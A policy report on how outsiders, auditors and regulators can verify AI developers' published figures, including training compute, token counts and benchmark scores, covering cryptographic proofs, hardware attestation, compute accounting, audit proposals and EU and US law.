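Two honest runs of the same training segment rarely give identical parameters, because computers round numbers and different chips add them in different orders. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. An auditor therefore has to allow some error, and a cheat can try to keep false results within that margin.

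Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measured how large the allowance needs to be. They repeated honest training on ten types of chip and recorded the differences in gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter during training. In their scheme, the developer commits to its checkpoints. A committee then repeats randomly selected segments and rejects any whose gradients differ by more than the variation between honest runs plus a safety margin.

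The scheme caught every attack in the tests, including one in which the trainer skipped a tenth of each batch of data. Verification by a five-member committee checking 5% of the segments would add an estimated 14.3% to the computation. The largest model tested was Qwen3-4B, which was only fine-tuned, and the 14.3% estimate is for training only 25 million of its parameters.

Su and colleagues also attacked a version of the memory test from Choi and colleagues. They slightly altered the training to change particular answers and succeeded 86% of the time, the same rate as with no check. This is a serious problem for detecting hidden backdoors but a smaller one for verifying headline figures, because the attack hardly changes how many tokens the model trained on.

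False alarms may be a bigger problem for a long audit. In tests by Su and colleagues, between 0% and 1.1% of honest segments failed. Even at 0.1%, an audit of 300 honest segments would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time, so auditors should investigate a single failure further before accusing anyone.

OVIG was designed for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model, and it assumes that most committee members are honest. It doesn't keep the training data private during an audit, so a frontier developer would be unlikely to accept it in this form.

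### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a computation gave a stated result without seeing the secret numbers that went into it. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to show that a model with private weights reached a stated score on public data. Outsiders could check a proof like this without trusting the developer or an auditor.

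*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to larger language models. The auditor first decides how to score the model. The developer then commits to the weights, and the auditor chooses the test text only after that, because a developer that knew the text in advance could train on it. The developer runs the model and produces a proof that the committed weights give the claimed score on that text.

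They also collected the costs of two older systems, Kaizen and ZKAudit, which prove that a developer carried out a training step correctly. The table adds zkLLM, which proves a single run of a model, with costs measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
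| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million | 328 s | 0.006 s |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 882 s | 0.13 s |
| zkLLM | One run of the model | 7 billion | 388 s | 2.4 s |
| zkLLMPoT | Score on 512 tokens | 1.3 billion | 41 to 59 s | 0.4 s |
| zkLLMPoT | Score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 s | under 0.5 s |

Proving a whole frontier training run this way isn't yet feasible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took at least 350,000 training steps. At Kaizen's speed, proving that many steps would take nearly ten years, even for a model about 160,000 times smaller. So zero-knowledge proofs can't yet establish a frontier model's token count or training compute.

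Proving a benchmark score is more realistic. If each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond fitted into 512 tokens, proving a 13-billion-parameter model's score would take about seven hours on one chip. However, the times for zkLLMPoT are sums of separate measurements of the model's components on artificial data, not timings of complete proofs of a real test. Attention takes most of the proving time, and the work it requires grows with the square of the text's length. If a model reasoned for 10,000 tokens before answering, proving the attention step would take roughly 400 times as much work as for 512 tokens, or about three hours per question for a model with only 1.3 billion parameters.

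The proof applies to a copy of the model whose weights have been rounded to whole numbers on a fixed scale, and the copy's score may differ slightly from the original's. The auditor also has to know the model's architecture, which reveals its parameter count, so the developer can't keep the model's size secret from the auditor.

Some schemes are faster but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes one that commits to all the model's intermediate results in about 6 milliseconds and then reveals a small sample for checking. The sample includes some of the weights, so the scheme isn't zero-knowledge. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so many machines can share the work, and checks the proofs against a published commitment to the weights. A customer could use this to confirm that an API serves the same model that earned the published score, which outsiders can't currently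 do for a closed model. Its reported proof sizes come from small models.

### Why a proved score can still be contaminated

A proof of a benchmark score shows that specific weights, given specific questions, produced answers that earned that score. The proof is just as valid if the developer trained the model on those questions, because any memorized answers are part of the weights. The proof also can't correct a faulty answer key or reveal that the developer tested 27 variants and proved only the best one's score.

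Choosing the questions after the commitment helps only if the questions are new. If the auditor picks 100 questions from a public set of 5,000, the developer could have trained on all 5,000 beforehand.

Re-running parts of the training also wouldn't reliably show whether the data included benchmark questions, because benchmarks are tiny. At 300 tokens per question, GPQA Diamond is about 60,000 tokens, or two billionths of the 33 trillion that V4-Pro trained on. An auditor might find the questions by searching the declared data, but a developer that wanted to hide them would leave them out of the declaration, and random checks would almost certainly miss the one segment that contained them.

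### Hardware that signs its own records

Chips could produce signed records of the computations they run. A chip with secure boot runs only approved system software, and a private key stored inside it lets that software sign statements that no one else can forge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes certificates of this kind, which could confirm that a model came from particular code and data or produced a particular evaluation result. In principle, such records could establish nearly every headline figure, including training tokens, training compute and benchmark scores.

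A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run a program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. The developer could supply its weights and the auditor its secret questions, and the program would release only the score. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on privacy technology. Certifying a frontier training run is much harder, because thousands of chips would have to keep consistent records. Baker and colleagues only outline how complete records might work, so no one has measured the overhead for a run of that size.

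Anyone relying on these records has to trust that the chip is secure, and secure hardware has a poor track record. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020, and that Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology. A developer also keeps its chips on its own premises and can take them apart. Most hardware flaws can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

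*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, simpler processor that monitors what goes in and out. Opening the enclosure would erase the signing key. The second processor could certify that training a model took less than a given amount of compute, without revealing the exact amount. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

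### Compute accounting

A developer can prove that it used at least a certain amount of compute by showing the computations it ran. Proving that it used no more than that is much harder, because the developer has to show that no other chips contributed. DeepSeek would have had this problem if it had tried to prove that V3 took only 2.788 million chip-hours.

Compute accounting tackles this by adding up all the chip-hours a company has and subtracting those that an auditor can tie to declared work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that the company then has to show that too few hours remain for a forbidden run. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s, which gives it 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and the auditor can account for 95% of them. At 50% of the chip's 16-bit speed, about 10¹⁵ operations per second, the remaining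 10.8 million hours could still perform

$$(10.8 \times 10^{6}) \times 3{,}600 \times (5 \times 10^{14}) \approx 1.9 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP,}$$

or about twice the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run. Compute accounting can therefore rule out only very large secret runs unless the records are nearly complete.

A company could make more room for undeclared work by overstating the compute its declared work used. If it says its training reached 33% utilization when it reached 50%, about a third of the declared hours are free for something else, enough for 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in this example. An auditor who re-ran part of the declared work could notice that it should have gone faster, but working out the best achievable speed for a given job is still an open research problem.

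Shavit's original proposal relies on inspecting chips. Each chip would save a hash of its share of the model's weights at random times, and the developer would have to provide a training transcript that accounts for every hash an inspector found. By his calculation, if a developer had 100,000 chips and the limit were 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP, inspecting about 3,000 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run at least twice the limit. For a limit of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, inspecting 60 chips a year would be enough, because a larger run leaves traces on more chips.

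Sensors outside the chip are another option. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cautions that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) took finer measurements with a current probe clamped to an Nvidia H200 chip. He recorded the current during permitted work, then looked for departures from that pattern. The system detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

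This was a good result, but the model had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson didn't test an operator who adapted to fool the detector. An operator could also corrupt the recordings used to set the alarm threshold. Adding 90 seconds of training to those 28 minutes of recordings made the system miss one kind of hidden training completely, with no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson describes two other 2026 studies that trained classifiers on labeled examples. The classifiers recognized training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but their detection rates fell below 50% against some disguises they hadn't seen before.

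*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data entering or leaving a group of chips, to show that the chips did no undeclared work. Like the current probe, the method covers only chips the auditor knows about.

Unregistered chips are probably the most basic weakness of compute accounting. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the other 4.5 million belong to smaller known companies or are attributed to China, but hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. Satellites and power records can help find large sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the amount of compute that matters gets smaller, finding hidden chips is the first part of verification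 to fail. Shavit writes that many older chips lack the security features his system needs, so it can only detect runs above a certain size.

### How ready the methods are

The main reviews agree that most of this technology isn't ready. In a July 2025 RAND working paper, Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but concluded that many of the tools were still unbuilt or untested against serious attempts to cheat. Until the tools were built and tested, they expected cheats to be able to get around both chips' security features and the sensors outside the chips. They considered whistleblower programs and staff interviews much closer to ready. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed still needed years of research, though physical inspections could often substitute for missing technology.

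These reviews examine whether rival governments could trust each other, which is a much harder test than checking a launch post. A cheating state might have its own hackers and chip factories, and the other side has to be sure that no secret training took place anywhere. Baker and colleagues note that narrower claims, such as a positive statement about how a developer used its compute, need only some of the verification methods. To prove a large token count, a company doesn't have to account for every chip it owns, and re-running a few dozen segments of the training would expose most exaggerations big enough to matter.

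The work from 2026 is encouraging but small in scale. The largest model in OVIG has 4 billion parameters and the largest in *zkLLMPoT* has 13 billion, while V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. Commitments do scale, because hashing a model's weights and training logs takes relatively little compute at any size. A developer could publish those hashes at its next launch, and an auditor who later got access to the files could at least confirm that nobody had changed them since.

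## Auditors, regulators and liability for false figures

An auditor who can read a developer's internal records can confirm most headline figures, including the training tokens and compute that outsiders have to take on trust. But the audits that governments and companies are now planning are mostly meant to check safety controls. For now, the main legal safeguard against false figures is the developer's liability for publishing them.

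### What the records would show

| Figure | Records that would confirm it | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The weight files, and server records showing that customers get that model | Very little |
| Training tokens | Logs giving the size of every training batch, and checkpoints | How much of the text was repeated, unless the auditor also sees the data |
| Training compute | Job schedules, chip monitoring data, and cloud or power bills | Work on chips missing from the records, and which runs to count |
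| Context length | Server settings, and the lengths of the training texts | How accurately the model uses a long text |
| Benchmark scores | Transcripts, harness code and a list of every evaluation run | Whether the score reflects the ability |

DeepSeek-V3 shows how this would work. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which would keep the whole cluster busy for

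$$\frac{2{,}788{,}000}{2{,}048} \approx 1{,}361 \text{ hours,}$$

or about 57 days. An auditor could look in the job schedule for those 57 days, then add up the batches in the training log to see whether they come to 14.8 trillion tokens. Electricity bills would be better evidence than DeepSeek's own logs, because faking them would take another company's help. Neither would rule out work on other chips.

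Internal records could also settle some disputes over launch claims. Server logs from September 2024 might show which model produced Reflection 70B's scores, and Meta's list of evaluation runs would replace the researchers' estimate of 27 private variants with an actual count. An auditor could search OpenAI's training data for FrontierMath solutions, though a search finds exact copies much more easily than reworded or translated ones.

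Comparisons with rivals are harder to audit, because an auditor usually sees only one company's records. Google's auditor could have confirmed Gemini Ultra's 90.0% on MMLU but not GPT-4's 86.4%. Auditors also can't determine from records what a figure should include. Even if an auditor used DeepSeek's accounts to confirm every chip-hour behind the $5.576 million, people could still disagree about whether that was the cost of V3.

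### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for auditing AI developers. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) the month the paper came out to promote outside audits. AVERI had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. The paper's other contributors come from more than 20 organizations, including METR and Epoch AI.

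It sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | Access that bears on headline figures | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | API access to several versions, written statements about training | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, compute records, some training data | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
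| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models and training data, detailed compute accounting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, hardware tests | Completely new ways of cheating |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible.

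An AAL-2 audit would verify benchmark scores much better than outsiders can now. The auditor would repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, look for cherry-picked results, and check that the model on sale is the one it examined. These checks would probably have caught the problems with o3 and Llama 4 before launch. An AAL-1 auditor could also rerun a benchmark, but would have to rely on the company to disclose which results it had left out.

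AAL-2 works less well for training compute. An auditor would see records of how the company allocated its chips, but Brundage and colleagues expect that, at the lower assurance levels, claims about compute will probably have to rest on trust. The records could still support a stated minimum, but a stated maximum would need AAL-3's compute accounting.

The proposal's auditors would examine misuse, unintended behavior, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. So a company could pass an AAL-2 audit without anyone checking the parameter count in its launch post, if no safety claim depended on it.

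An audited company may behave well only while the auditor is watching. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran more cleanly during emissions tests. An AI developer could give the auditor a specially tuned model. Comparing its replies with the public model's would help, but a comparison made in March is weak evidence about the model on sale in June. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit results to lapse when the model changes materially.

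### Who pays the auditor, and who is qualified

If a developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the developer happy. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become rubber stamps, as they think some financial audits did before the 2008 crisis. They would forbid fees that depend on the result and bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the client.

They would also limit how much an auditor earns from any one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but this may not be workable with so few frontier developers. An auditor with six equal clients would get 17% of its fees from each.

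Companies have long paid their own financial auditors, so it is reasonable to ask why AI should be different. After the Enron scandal, the United States kept that arrangement and created a board to oversee the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for AI, along with research into payment by insurers, regulators or an industry fund, but they concede there is little evidence about which approach works best. Insurers have a strong incentive to assess risks accurately because they pay for mistakes, but they would have much less reason to care whether a token count is correct.

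Qualified auditors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, and many experts own shares in the companies they would have to audit. This is a serious obstacle to safety audits but a smaller one to checking headline figures, because competent engineers can count parameters and add up training batches without being specialists in biological weapons.

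Cost is a bigger problem for small developers. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would equal about 0.01% of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter, but a tenth of what IBM spent on Granite 3 8B.

Developers also worry about secrecy, particularly if one auditor works for several competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises under non-disclosure agreements, and that only some members of the audit team see the most sensitive material. They point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers. An auditor could also confirm a published figure without releasing the logs behind it.

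### What European officials can demand

The EU's AI Act gives officials access to nearly every headline figure. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Under Annex XI of the Act, the documentation must include the model's architecture and number of parameters (DATUREX, *Annex XI*), as well as the number of data points, training compute and training time (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Developers of the most advanced models must also include their evaluation results.

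Companies that build products on a model have a right to some of this information. Annex XII, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), again includes the number of parameters and also covers the context length. But the Act lets developers protect trade secrets, so a customer may get a vague answer.

The public gets much less. Developers must publish a summary of the content used for training, according to Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025). In the Commission's template for the summary, they report the amount of text in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion and V4-Pro's 33 trillion would both fall in the top band. Readers therefore get a very rough figure, and they still have to trust the developer to pick the right band.

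The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act, and a developer that gives misleading answers risks the same fine. If Anthropic's revenue continued at its third-quarter pace, 3% of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion. Under Kartik's model of costly lying, figures given to the Commission should be fairly reliable.

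However, this penalty is for misleading the Commission. A developer could give officials the correct compute figure and publish a different one at launch without breaking Article 91. That would be reckless, since the Commission would have the correct figure on file, but the file is confidential, so readers wouldn't see the mismatch.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than 30 developers received them. The main subjects were cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, infers that the Office expects them to have drafted their documentation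 and checked whether their models count as a systemic risk. That check involves training compute, so officials may already have figures that the public can't see.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The three are very similar, except that Illinois requires audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). Developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports. They must also send state officials their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents.

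These reports contain few of the figures in a launch post. Reports required by California must give the model's release date, supported languages, output types and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments. A developer can meet these requirements without publishing the model's parameter count, number of training tokens, training compute or context length.

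SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk, the developer's management of it, or the developer's compliance with its own safety framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A developer could therefore break the law by publishing a false score on a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons, but probably not by publishing one on FrontierMath. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far below the European maximum.

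California's whistleblower protection is similarly limited. It covers certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of SB 53, so someone who revealed an invented token count might have to rely on other laws. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process.

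Illinois is also the only one of the three to require independent audits. A large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor examines compliance with the law and the company's internal controls. Greenberg Traurig adds that auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts of interest, and that the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report.

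These audits would check a headline figure only where the safety framework relies on it. If a framework commits a developer to extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain score on a hacking test, the auditor has good reason to examine that score but could ignore the mathematics results on the launch page. Only the state's attorney general, not outsiders, can sue to enforce the Illinois law, as Wilson Sonsini notes.

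### The White House's December deadline

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor to assess whether they work, and oversight by a board committee, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

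In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the 31st and to have minimum standards for the controls by the end of January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The accord doesn't require auditors to verify parameters, tokens, compute or context length. But the controls include monitoring what models can do in areas such as cybersecurity, so an auditor might examine some dangerous-capability tests. The auditors report to the board committee, and the accord's four commitments don't include publishing their findings. Outsiders might therefore learn nothing more about the figures in a launch post, even from a thorough audit.

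Government testers could do some of this work instead, without depending on developers for fees, but they can face political pressure. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and the request raised concerns about the center's independence.

### Truthfulness and disclosure

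American securities and consumer law impose a broad duty on companies to be truthful in what they choose to say, but a much narrower duty to disclose figures.

The main rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements about material facts in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule also covers half-truths, which are true statements that mislead because of what they leave out.

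In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that SEC Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure silence. It compared pure silence to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that he had dessert. By this reasoning, a developer that publishes no parameter count is silent, while one that tests 27 variants and publishes only the best benchmark score, without disclosing the others, is closer to telling a half-truth. A court would still have to decide whether the undisclosed results mattered to investors.

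Rule 10b-5 applies to private companies too. In April 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app nate, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $42 million. They alleged that Saniger told investors AI completed purchases automatically, when the automation rate was effectively zero and contractors did the work by hand. The investors had bought shares relying on a technical claim they could not easily check from outside.

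Consumer law can be stricter in one respect, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before advertising it. A company can therefore break the law by publishing a figure it never tested properly.

The FTC's 2025 case against Workado resembles a dispute over a benchmark score. Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the company had tuned the model only for academic writing and that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, little better than guessing. The settlement required Workado to have and keep reliable evidence for future accuracy claims. The same principle could apply to a frontier developer that advertised a score from one system and sold another.

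Neither law gives an ordinary outsider an easy way to see a developer's records. The SEC and the FTC can demand documents, but shareholders who sue for fraud must first describe the deception in specific terms. Under a 1995 law, they usually can't obtain the company's internal documents until a judge allows the case to proceed. A shareholder who merely suspected that a token count was false would probably lose before seeing any training logs.

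### What changed when Anthropic listed

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. It was already liable if it deceived investors who bought its shares privately, but since the listing more people can sue it and more have a reason to check its statements.

Investors who bought shares covered by the offering document can sue over a material falsehood in it, generally without proving that Anthropic intended to deceive. Anthropic's directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they made a reasonable investigation, so they had good reason to check the figures beforehand. Anthropic must also publish regular financial reports, which its chief executive and finance chief must personally certify.

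Publishing a false benchmark score has become riskier for Anthropic too. If the share price falls when this is revealed, investors can sue over a measurable loss, though they would have to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. Federal law also protects employees of listed companies from retaliation if they report what they reasonably believe is securities fraud, which could include a false technical figure that matters to investors.

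The auditors of Anthropic's annual accounts will examine its spending on compute, but they have no duty to rerun its benchmarks or count its parameters. The listing also does not require Anthropic to publish Claude's size, training tokens or training compute, unless omitting one would make something else in its filings misleading.

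## Which figures laws and public programmes can rest on

A figure that triggers a legal duty or decides who gets public money has to meet four requirements. The rule must define it precisely enough that two people calculating it honestly would get roughly the same number. The developer must be able to estimate it before the duty applies. It should be hard to manipulate, and it should track what the rule is about, which for most AI laws is whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous.

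| Figure | Can a rule define it? | Known in advance? | Hard to manipulate? | Tracks ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Yes, by specifying total or active | Yes | No, a developer can train a smaller model on more text | Loosely |
| Training tokens | Only with a rule about repeated text | Mostly | No, outsiders can't check the count | Loosely |
| Training compute | Only with rules about which stages count | Yes, roughly | Partly | Better than parameters or tokens alone |
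| Context length | Yes, if it means the accepted length | Yes | No, a developer can change a server setting | Hardly at all |
| Benchmark scores | Only with a fixed version, harness and settings | Only as a forecast | No | More directly, but unevenly |

Parameter counts are the easiest of these to check, at least for open-weight models, but they would work badly in a law. A rule for models with over 100 billion active parameters would cover GPT-3, from 2020, but not DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion and is far more capable. Counting total parameters instead would rank Wu Dao 2.0, from 2021, above V4-Pro.

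### The legal thresholds

Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. This lower threshold applies to models that generate language, images or video, except those that can do only a narrow job, such as transcribing speech.

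California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Similar laws in New York and Illinois use the same threshold. If H100 chips ran at half their rated 16-bit speed and cost $2 an hour each, 10²⁵ operations would cost about $11 million and 10²⁶ about $110 million.

The European Commission considered it impossible to list every ability that makes a model general-purpose. It preferred compute because one number reflects both model size and the amount of training data, and developers can estimate it fairly easily. It conceded that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

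### What counts toward the European total

As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's abilities. Some of the Commission's examples of what does and doesn't count are surprising.

| Counts | Doesn't have to count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the parameters | Evaluations and safety testing |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
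| Training other models whose weights went into this one | Training a "parent" model that this one learned to imitate |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Training reward models, which score the model's answers during training |

A developer can use either of Epoch AI's two main methods, starting from its chips or from the model's design. The Commission gives the 6*ND* rule for some dense models, where *N* is the total number of parameters. A developer of a mixture-of-experts model has to count the operations actually performed. An operation on 4-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers.

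The estimate must be accurate, in the developer's best judgment, to within 30% of the reported figure, and the developer must write down its assumptions. This margin is much stricter than the factor of 3 that Epoch AI allows for its most confident estimates, but a developer has its own logs to work from.

Developers have to make this estimate before the main training run starts, because they allocate chips in advance. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, give the figure to two significant digits and explain the method. If it is below, they must keep monitoring total compute, including after release.

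### DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run used an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6*ND* rule, 3% below the European threshold of 10²⁵. The estimate leaves out attention and everything DeepSeek did after the main run, so the total is probably above the threshold.

However, DeepSeek may not have to count all of that later work. The Commission excludes the training of parent models, such as the specialists that V4-Pro was trained to imitate, but any private training text those specialists generated would still count.

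Suppose the work that does count adds 10%, for a true total of 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If *E* is the reported estimate and *T* the true total, the Commission accepts the estimate when

$$0.7E \leq T \leq 1.3E.$$

So any estimate from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.53 × 10²⁵ would be accurate enough. Two careful engineers could both follow the guidelines and produce estimates on opposite sides of the threshold. The same is true of any model with a true total between 0.7 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁵. The margin wouldn't excuse a developer that deliberately left out a stage it knew about, because the resulting estimate wouldn't reflect its best judgment. The margin also isn't part of the Act, which only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret with authority.

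The result matters especially for open-weight developers, because the Act exempts many open-source models from its documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. Outsiders can't determine whether V4-Pro is exempt, since they have to trust DeepSeek's token count.

A developer above the threshold can still use benchmark results and other evidence to argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. The developer bears the burden of proof, must keep meeting its duties while the Commission decides, and can't base its argument on its safeguards. This is a reasonable way to correct a crude threshold. The developer of a model trained with 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP might have a good case in 2026, when the largest known training run is about 50 times the threshold.

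### For and against compute

The best argument for basing rules on compute is that officials can know it early. A developer must reserve chips months before training, whereas a benchmark threshold can't trigger any duty until there is a model to test. Compute also leaves physical evidence, so a developer that understates it has to produce chip records, cloud bills and electricity bills that match the false figure.

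This evidence has become weaker as data centers have grown. At half its 8-bit speed, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁵ operations in about two and a half hours and 10²⁶ in about a day. An inspector with only the site's monthly power bill could easily miss a computation of either size.

The main argument against using compute as a threshold is that it tracks ability poorly when training methods improve. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover GPT-4.5, at about 4 × 10²⁶, but miss the more capable GPT-5, at about 6 × 10²⁵. V4-Pro, which is probably close to 10²⁵, is a less striking example of the same problem.

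Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when it answers. A customer who lets a model reason for ten times as long may get much better results, but the training total stays the same.

Another gap is that a developer could train a private model with 10²⁶ FLOP, then use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a smaller one to imitate it. The smaller model would be below the European threshold, though much of its ability came from the larger run. Under the Commission's wording, a developer could also reduce its compute total by publishing the synthetic data it had generated. The Commission can partly close these gaps by designating a model as a systemic risk whatever its compute, but it has to notice the model first.

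Finally, developers report training compute themselves, and even companies that build on closed models usually don't know the figure. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the model's original training compute. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that can't know or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

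The Act requires the Commission to update its thresholds when necessary, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. It isn't obvious whether to lower the threshold, because better algorithms mean that a given danger takes less compute, or to raise it, because a growing number of models exceed it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising it. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026.

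### How many models will pass

Two forecasts from spring 2025 predicted rapid growth in the number of frontier AI models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the total compute used for AI and divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) started from spending on the largest training run and the number of notable models released each year.

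| Threshold | Date | Median | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 | Kumar and Manning |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 | Kumar and Manning |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Start of 2027 | about 30 | about 10 to 80 | Epoch AI |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 | Epoch AI |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch AI's run from its conservative scenario to its aggressive one. The two forecasts roughly agree. Epoch AI's medians double every year, which gives about 120 models at the start of 2029, within Kumar and Manning's range.

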